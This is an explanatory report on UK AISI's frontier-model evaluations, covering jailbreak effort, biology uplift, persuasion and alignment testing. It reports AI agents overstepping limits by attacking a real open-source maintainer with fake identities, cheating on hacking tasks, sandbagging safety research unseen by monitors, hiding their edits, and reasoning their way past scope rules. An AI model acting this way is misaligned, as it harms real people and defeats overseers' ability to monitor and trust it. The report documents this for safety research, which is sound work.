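The first step matters because a developer that has never said what its safeguards must prevent can dismiss almost any breach as minor. The last step leaves the decision with the developer, although AISI recommends that it show its reasoning to outside critics.

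In spring 2026, a configuration problem reported by Digital Watch prevented the usual retest of GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards. The public knows that the first version failed, but must rely on OpenAI's claim that the last one is better.

### Why AISI measures effort

If testers eventually bypass every safeguard, a pass-or-fail test cannot distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones, so AISI measures how much work a bypass takes. Bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

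The effort needed to get past safeguards can also be used to estimate risk. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example safety case, which the institute wrote with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, an imaginary developer has experts attack its safeguards, sometimes one part at a time, and uses the results to estimate how much the safeguards would slow down a malicious user. The developer then puts that estimate into an "uplift model", along with evidence about the AI's abilities and about who might misuse it, to estimate how much real-world misuse the safeguards would prevent.

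Safeguards that take hours to break can reduce the number of people who misuse a model. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people want a model's help with a serious crime, and only one in 20 has the skill and patience to spend six hours breaking its safeguards. The safeguards would then cut the number who get help to 50. But if one of the 50 posts a jailbreak that anyone can copy, the other 950 no longer need six hours. The developer has to notice and block the jailbreak quickly, so the worked example includes a continuous check on risk after release.

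Break-in times also depend on the attacker's skill and leave out the work done by machines. The six-hour figure is for an expert, and AISI expects novices to need far longer. The anthrax demonstration relied on software, and companies now automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI reports in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks. As attackers automate too, AISI will have to publish the computing power used in a break-in along with the human time.

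### Weak safeguards or strong testers?

The profile claims that AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. This closely matches the institute's own Trends Report, which says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Most people would consider a universal jailbreak for biological misuse a major gap. Whether the jailbreak reflects weak safeguards or skilled testers depends on the model.

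AISI found weak safeguards in some recent systems. Some systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, so these failures did not depend on the skill of AISI's testers.

The testers' skill and inside access explain much more of their success against the best-defended systems. Their success against OpenAI in summer 2025 shows that a determined expert with the company's help can bypass its safeguards, but it doesn't show that an ordinary criminal could.

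The best-known evidence that safeguards have become harder to break comes from the Trends Report, which compares two models released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes by finding and using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both models. If different companies did, the gap may reflect a difference between the companies more than progress over time. AISI also found similarly large gaps between models released at about the same time.

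OpenAI's repairs over the summer are better evidence of progress, since the testers were attacking one company's safeguards throughout. AISI also saw significant improvement in some other systems after their makers added extra layers of protection, mainly against biological misuse. Outside biology, it often found jailbreaks much more easily. This may be partly because requests for help with pathogens have fewer innocent uses than requests for help with software flaws, so a company can block more pathogen requests without annoying its customers.

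More capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), which fits AISI's conclusion that how well a model is safeguarded depends most on the company's own effort.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports further progress since GPT-5.5. In the company's own tests of hacking jailbreaks, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by nearly four-fifths. However, a red team needs only one jailbreak that works reliably. The figures also cover only hacking, so they don't show whether biological safeguards improved as much.

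So the effort needed to get around safeguards has probably risen a lot for biological misuse at the companies that invested most, but there is much less evidence of a rise elsewhere. AISI regards safeguards as a way to gain time. The cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, so someone will eventually offer the same ability without safeguards. Governments can prepare until then, and how urgently they need to depends on what the models can do.

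### Do models know more than scientists?

AISI's broadest tests of scientific knowledge are two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry. Each has more than 280 open-ended questions about general knowledge, laboratory techniques, experimental design and the output of scientific software. AISI also gave the questions to people with relevant PhDs or equivalent professional experience, who averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

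In 2022, the leading model scored about 40% below the experts in biology, with around 23% of the available marks. Models first beat the human average in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than the experts, with roughly 61% of the marks. Models' chemistry scores were catching up quickly.

These results don't mean that a model is a better scientist than a person with a PhD. Few biologists know every branch of biology, so a model that has read about all of them has an advantage on broad tests. The expert group also included some people whose experience was in biosecurity policy, not laboratory work.

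The questions about experiments that have gone wrong come closer to testing the practical help a model could give. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions, while the best models scored a little over 80%. Every frontier model AISI was testing by late 2025 did better than the experts. However, other AI models marked the answers, and AISI says it is still working on how to check such markers.

AISI also tested advice based on pictures, because a beginner may not know how to describe what has gone wrong. Models first outperformed experts on these questions in mid-2025. The models were weaker at longer tasks. Agents with search and scientific software, for example, could find the genetic sequences they needed for a design task but struggled to complete the whole design.

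### Help for people without training

In the experiment most relevant to misuse, two groups of non-experts had to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from genetic material. One group could use frontier models and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with models, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

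Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so "4.7 times the odds" does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If *p* is the success rate with the internet alone, the rate with a model is:

4.7*p* ÷ (1 − *p* + 4.7*p*)

AISI reported the ratio without the two success rates, so readers can tell that models helped but not how many people ended up with a usable plan. If 5% of the internet group had succeeded, about 20% of the group using models would have, and if half the internet group had succeeded, the figure would be 82%.

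AISI judges the feasibility of protocols written by models by scoring each one out of 10. A score below five means that an essential part is missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. Laboratory trials of selected protocols confirmed that some would work, which makes the scores more believable, but the trials don't show that the people who wrote a plan could have carried it out.

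The evidence conflicts on whether language models help novices do hard laboratory tasks. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at such tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weak evidence that the model caused their success, because people who use it more may also be more careful or motivated.

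A separate laboratory trial in 2025, by the research group Active Site, found that models did not give novices the expected boost. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, analysed the participants' conversations. It found that the models often gave wrong advice, a separate cause from the commonly cited lack of tacit knowledge (practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work). Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

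This makes the trial less reassuring than it first looked. If lack of practical skill had been the only obstacle, better models would have changed little. But wrong advice was also an obstacle, and AI companies are removing it as they improve their products. More accurate advice doesn't prove that novices would now succeed, and only another trial with current models could settle that. AISI's Trends Report includes studies of novices, but it dates from December 2025 and so doesn't cover current models.

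### Removing dangerous data before training

Because users can strip the refusals and filters from open-weight models, developers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous information by filtering it out of the training data. Some cite this filtering as a reason why releasing a model openly is acceptable. In the Trends Report, AISI called the early evidence promising but was unsure how well the method worked in practice.

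*Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Xander Davies of AISI's red team co-wrote, found that filtering dangerous information out of training data made language models much harder to tamper with than adding safeguards after training did. An important limitation was that a filtered model could still use such information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

On 26 October 2026 AISI published a test of the same idea on protein language models. These specialised biological models learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text, and scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and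 others with viral proteins removed.

Filtering viral proteins out of the training data limited how much larger models improved on those proteins, with little effect on others. The researchers scored predictions about mutations by how well they matched the ranking from laboratory measurements, with 1 as a perfect match. From the smallest to the largest model, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. The score for other proteins rose by about 0.23 in both cases. The effect varied by virus family, and retroviruses were the only one for which the researchers could be confident that the filter had made predictions worse.

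Further training on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance. This took less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model. That figure excludes the cost of finding suitable data, but most of that data is public. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the method as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable".

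The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with safeguards that people can remove at almost no cost, and filtering looked strong by comparison. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in that study would also cost less than $100 today, so its resistance is strong only by the low standards of open-weight safeguards.

Reversing the effect of filtering cost three to six times as much for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the 650-million-parameter one, so filtering might become a real obstacle in much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used one family of models and trained them for less time than the original developers had. They expect longer training to increase the effect of filtering. They measured the models' skill with viral proteins, and no accepted test yet translates that skill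 into a risk of harm.

### Can coding agents rebuild the tools?

A developer worried about misuse can instead keep a biological tool private and let only approved people use it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the second study of 26 October, tested whether coding agents could get around that by building their own version. Agents received the training data and either the summary or the full text of a scientific paper, and had 12 hours on one graphics chip with no internet access. The study tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. Claude Fable 5 refused the task.

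Each agent tried to rebuild three tools, making three attempts at each tool with each amount of information, for 72 attempts in all. The researchers tested one function of each tool and expressed the agent's score as a percentage of the original tool's score.

| Tool | Complexity score | Best genuine result | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tool for designing molecules | 25.7 | 102% | $12.73 |
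| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 42.7 | 112.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | 72.9 | 60%, with unnatural results | $31.24 |

The agents worked towards a single measure, which the original developers had no reason to do, so scores above 100% do not mean that the agents built better tools. On the first tool, all four agents roughly matched the original even when given only the paper's summary.

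The models did not clearly reproduce the third tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on average, but it submitted a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a working design tool. Claude Opus 5 reached 60%, but almost all of its structures lacked a feature common in natural proteins. The time limit may have been the obstacle, since the tool's official training code scored zero in the same 12 hours.

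The agents may also have memorized some of the answers. ProteinMPNN's code has been public since 2022, and an automated check found signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild it, compared with only 3 of 24 for the private tool. The private tool's results are therefore more informative about managed access, even though it was the simplest of the three tools.

The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that coding agents could undermine limits on access to these tools by rebuilding them. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, argues in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that developers of powerful biological models should check who their users are, because coding agents can also do the retraining that reverses a data filter. The Institute's study suggests that such checks would work better for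 complex tools than for simple ones, at least for now.

Both studies suggest that controlling access to data could be another defence. The filtered models needed the removed sequences to recover, and the researchers gave the coding agents their training data. Withholding data on the most dangerous viruses could therefore make both routes harder. But most of the relevant protein data is already public, so new controls would mainly protect data that scientists have yet to publish.

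## Testing whether chatbots change people's opinions

AISI's persuasion experiments measure the effect a model has on the person talking to it, while its hacking and biology tests measure how much a model could help someone do harm. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* explains that chatbots can now argue a case instantly and in detail, so someone could use them to influence what people think and do.

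In December 2025 AISI saw little evidence that anyone was maliciously using chatbots to change opinions at scale. Six months later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cited reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold text conversations with the public. These reports don't show that the conversations changed anyone's mind. Covert influence by a hostile state is still a security problem, which is probably why AISI kept studying persuasion when it dropped bias from its remit.

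### How the experiments worked

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who came from AISI and several universities, including Oxford, Stanford and MIT, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

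Each participant read statements of a political opinion, rated their agreement from 0 to 100 and explained their view. People in the treatment group then chatted with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. They had to send between two and ten messages, and afterwards they rated their agreement again. A control group gave ratings without a persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. The control group allowed them to separate the model's influence from the changes that occur when people answer the same question twice.

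The models argued for 707 positions on subjects such as immigration, health and tax, with a balance of left-leaning and right-leaning views. The study consisted of three experiments, which Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025:

- The first, with 29,560 people, compared models of different sizes and collected conversations for later training.
- The second, with 27,605 people, tested whether further training made models more persuasive.
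- The third, with 19,812 people, tested leading commercial models of the time, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

### How far opinions moved

On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points towards the model's position. Among people who disagreed at the start, the average was 15.2 points. A 200-word argument written by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more.

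An effect of 9.4 points means that if 100 people's agreement with a proposal would average 50 out of 100 without a conversation, it would average about 59 after they talked to the model. Each person might have moved by 9.4 points, or 20 people might have moved by 47 points while the other 80 stayed where they were. The average would be the same in both cases. It also doesn't mean that nine people changed sides, because someone who goes from 20 to 29 still disagrees with the proposal.

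When the researchers followed up with people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original shift in opinion remained. A 9-point shift, for example, would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points.

### What made a model more persuasive

The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and the information they had about the participant. The table shows the average effect without each change and how many points the change added.

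| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open-weight models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
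| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that post-training (further training after a model has learned from its initial mass of text) and prompting matter more than model size or personalisation. The evidence is strong on personalisation, which never added more than one point by any method. The models received people's initial views and their reasons, and in some tests also their age, gender and party. This information helped very little, although many people have feared that AI would make political microtargeting much more powerful.

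The comparison between post-training and size is less clear. The largest gain, 3.5 points, is between two versions of GPT-4o that outsiders believe are the same size. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so nobody outside the company can say which part of the training made the difference.

The researchers' own post-training had mixed results. They first trained open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, which produced no significant gain. They then trained a separate model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, and used it to choose from at least 12 replies that the chatbot generated at each turn. This worked well for open-weight models but added only 0.6 points for commercial ones, less than the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

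The most worrying result for a government may be that of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing among its replies raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, so someone running a covert campaign would not need access to a frontier model, and a company's safeguards would not stop them.

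### More claims, less accuracy

The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their conversations. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than instructing it to tell stories, appeal to a person's moral values or listen at length before arguing. Each extra claim was associated with a gain in persuasiveness of about 0.3 points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions tested.

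The newer GPT-4o was also less accurate when instructed to use facts, with 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that if a campaigner combined the most effective model, training and instructions, the average shift would rise to 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conditions. Multiplying these averages gives nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

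The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model supplying a lot of facts may run out of good ones and start using weaker material.

The accuracy figures depend on another AI model, a version of GPT-4o with web search, which checked 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated well (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave the professionals only 198 messages, all written by the older GPT-4o, so the comparison did not cover the newer models, which had the largest drops in accuracy.

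### From a paid survey to an election

The experiments measured how chatbots affect the opinions of people already talking to them, but a campaign would first have to get people to start the conversation. Participants received a fixed fee and could stop after two messages, yet on average they sent seven and stayed for nine minutes. That suggests they were interested, but they had already signed up for a study, whereas a voter at home can leave at any time. If only one voter in 100 had such a conversation, a shift of 9.4 points among them would move average opinion across the electorate by less than 0.1 points.

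The participants were not a representative sample of the British public. Reweighting the results by age, sex and education barely changed them, but it cannot correct for any greater willingness among participants to spend time talking to a chatbot.

The study also tested only one conversation per issue. More conversations might add to the effect, or people might grow tired of the arguments. Nobody argued the other side, whereas in an election opposing campaigns could use similar chatbots, and much of their influence might cancel out. The one-month follow-up gives some idea of how well the effect lasts in ordinary life, because participants had spent weeks reading news and talking to other people, but it didn't test deliberate attempts to change their minds back.

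Finally, people who agree with a policy may not vote for a party that supports it. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* discusses another study, published in *Nature* in December 2025, that came closer to measuring effects on voting. It tested how conversations with AI affected voters' stated preferences in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, though these can differ from how people vote.

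The *Science* study did not compare the models with human persuaders either, so it could not show whether a campaign would do better with a chatbot than with a good volunteer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* made that comparison, using human persuaders who included four world debating champions, and found the AI more persuasive. A campaign can also run many more copies of a chatbot than there are champion debaters to hire.

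### When voters ask the questions

People also use chatbots to look things up, and AISI's evidence on this is more reassuring. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had recently asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs. The question was broad, so some of these people may not have been deciding how to vote. LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) describes a newer survey of more than 2,000 British adults, which found that the use of AI for political information was growing.

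Luettgau and colleagues then ran trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. They researched two of the topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. The chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than the search engine users.

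The researchers concluded that chatbots and search engines increased knowledge to the same extent, a slightly stronger claim than their results support. They had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 on their statistical scale as negligible. Their estimate of 0.02 fell within those limits, but the plausible range ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so they could not rule out a small difference.

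These results are milder than those in *Science* mainly because the trials tested something different. Participants were looking for information, and most of the chatbots had no instructions to push a view. The trials measured belief in facts, while the *Science* study measured agreement with opinions. They also compared chatbots with search engines, so a chatbot that changed beliefs as much as a search did would appear to have no effect.

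In a separate trial by Luettgau and colleagues, GPT-4o instructed to be persuasive changed beliefs no more than the ordinary version did. This result is harder to reconcile with the *Science* study. The most likely explanation is that the model argued for a randomly chosen side. If it pushed some people towards a true statement and others away from it, these effects would largely cancel out in the average. The trial is therefore weak evidence that voters can resist a chatbot that always argues for the same side.

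### Flattery and hidden identity

A chatbot can also affect opinions by agreeing with whatever the user already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (*Ask Don't Tell*, 2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and reworded each as a series of claims. They gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two AI models score the replies for flattery and excessive agreement.

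Sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher when users made claims than when they asked questions. They were higher still when the user sounded certain or wrote "I believe". Having the model turn a claim into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a plain question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. But users can easily try the remedy by asking whether a plan is good instead of saying that it is.

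Participants in the *Science* study knew that they might be talking to an AI, but people targeted by a covert campaign would not, unless the chatbot admitted it. *RealityTest* (2026), another AISI study, collected 3,152 written and spoken questions that people in 49 countries said they would use to find out whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers then put the most direct questions, such as "Are you an AI?", to models playing roles like a bank's customer service agent.

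The share of replies in which a model admitted to being an AI ranged from 8% to 92% across 17 text models, and from 10% to 57% across six speech models. The wording of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did. A single instruction never to admit to being an AI, which anyone running a covert campaign could add, cut the rate to between 3% and 27%, even though the researchers tried it only on the models that had done best. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% with no role or instruction to below 5%.

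These rates probably make detection look easier than it is, because only 31% of the questions people suggested were direct. Others asked about the speaker's life or proposed a video call. In scenarios involving deception, such as scams, people were less likely to ask directly, and models were less likely to admit to being an AI when asked directly.

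## Testing how models behave, and the August 2026 incident

In its tests of hacking, biology and persuasion, AISI assumes that someone wants to misuse the model. It also tests what models do when the user wants nothing harmful. In those tests it looks for alignment, which it defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people have given it.

In an alignment test, testers give a model a legitimate task that it could also finish in a forbidden way, and count how often it does so. A single success can show that a model has an ability, but measuring how often it misbehaves takes many runs. A model that breaks the rules in one task out of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 test runs without a violation. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, it would break the rules about 1,000 times a day at that rate.

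AISI has published alignment tests since at least November 2025, when it reported on three Claude models. It posted three more studies between 20 and 27 April 2026. In the first, researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. Despite their precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name and who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The second study looked at how a model's surroundings affect whether it acts against its user's intentions.

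The third tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Companies now use models for that research, and a model that deliberately did it badly could hide flaws in itself or its successors. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar case from November, when OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on the company's own safety research tasks, such as red-teaming. OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is hard to tell from a lack of skill. In December 2025, AISI had compared ten methods of detecting it.

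### Cheating on hacking tasks

On 21 July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. It defined cheating as any shortcut to the goal that went outside the task's limits or broke an explicit rule. For instance, some models searched the web for answers, and some probed the software that ran the test.

AISI gave five models 475 runs each. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked the models about the cheating afterwards, the models said their behaviour was wrong less than half the time.

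The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, 67 runs against 37, is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. The differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. Both comparisons treat the runs as independent, although cheating may be more likely on some tasks than on others.

Even if every attempt to cheat had worked, rates of 8% to 14% would be too low to account for the rise in hacking scores since 2025. But they are high enough to affect close comparisons between models. Asking a model whether it cheated is also no substitute for reading the record of what it did.

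### The incident of 25 to 28 July

The incident took place in late July, and AISI disclosed it on 4 August. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one and ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. OpenAI (2026) explained in its own statement on 4 August that agents had to get through three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

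AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but didn't cover what they were allowed to do on the internet.

In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. The table combines AISI's figures with a count of runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

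| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 35%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

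The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target through software it relies on. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files directly to real people and tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems.

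GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were milder. It used login credentials that the other company's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services, and put a server carrying attack code on the public internet. The code was meant for the test range, the set-up didn't work, and OpenAI reported no evidence that any real system had contacted the server.

AISI found no real-world harm, although some of the actions had a limited effect outside the test. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm, and that alert people, not technical barriers, prevented it.

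### Detection, disclosure and the return to testing

On the morning of 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test started investigating within minutes and found the malicious code on the project's public page. AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

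The response was quick, but the incident was discovered late. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems, because nobody had set up live monitoring for this test.

AISI told OpenAI about its model's part on 3 August, six days after the discovery and one day before the public heard. It also told GitHub, the website that hosted the project, before publishing. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to warn the users the agents had contacted.

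AISI then looked for earlier cases it might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 records of past tests when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's experience suggests that such searches can miss incidents. Its first scan, of roughly 141,000 records, found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first scan had missed it by leaving out a set of tests that also had internet access.

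On 1 October AISI published an account of its security changes and the work still to do. The changes include tighter control of internet access and closer monitoring of tests. AISI had resumed range tests by November, when it ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's safeguards against hacking were switched off for that test. AISI has therefore kept one of the two conditions behind the July incident, but the other, open internet access, is no longer standard in its hacking tests.

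### Replaying the attack

In its reasoning during the July test, Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", a character invented for the exercise. If that mistake explained the attack, correcting it should stop the model from attacking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI published on 23 October.

The researchers started from the automatically generated summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on just before it submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that described real people as simulated and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then either asked the model directly about the maintainer or let it continue while another AI system made up the internet's responses.

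With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When left to continue the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. With an added section telling it not to attack, it continued attacking in only 3 of 25 runs.

So a factual mistake can't be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It pointed to a file in the project for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. It argued that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. It also cited dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026.

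Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such arguments, all of which favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, whether or not its conclusions were true. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. With such limited access, AISI can describe the fault in detail but cannot establish its cause.

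Other models had a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

Such reasoning also makes models harder to supervise, because a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for bad intentions may find a plausible excuse instead. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

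### The same behaviour in simulations

AISI had meanwhile built a larger test to find out how common the July behaviour was. Researchers ran it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release and published the results on 28 September. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 generated scenarios in which a model faces a hard hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. AI models, mainly Claude Opus 5, simulated every response from the outside world, so the model being tested could not reach anything real. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off.

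GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) stresses that the filters exist to block such activity, so the rates describe what a model attempts without them.

Souly and colleagues looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of bounds in early tests. In 82% of those runs, the model asked for permission to take a particular step. It always got the same automatic reply, to go on and use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. An employee might also take that answer from a manager as a yes, so some of these cases are weak evidence of bad conduct. The cases are more worrying when Astra had already noted in its reasoning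 that the reply was automatic, or when it never asked.

Astra took unsanctioned action in 26 of 50 runs of the standard version of these scenarios, but in only 4 of 49 after the researchers added one line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The July agents were not given such a line. It might have prevented much of what happened, but the remaining rate of 8% (with a 95% interval of about 3% to 19%) is too high to rely on the instruction for safety.

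Järviniemi and colleagues extended the test to eight models in October. They also analysed why models stopped short of an attack, according to the models' reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
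| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but the scores are not equally reliable. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might attack more often if the attack were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the test was not over when the model reached the limit on how much text it can process.

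These percentages don't predict how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use, because AISI asked for scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour and every run begins after other approaches have failed. The comparison between models is more useful, since they all faced the same scenarios.

The list of models includes Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld from AISI at its launch in September, and the researchers could read the full written reasoning of all eight models. By late October, the companies had therefore given AISI more access than their accounts of 2025 describe.

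### Do models notice the test?

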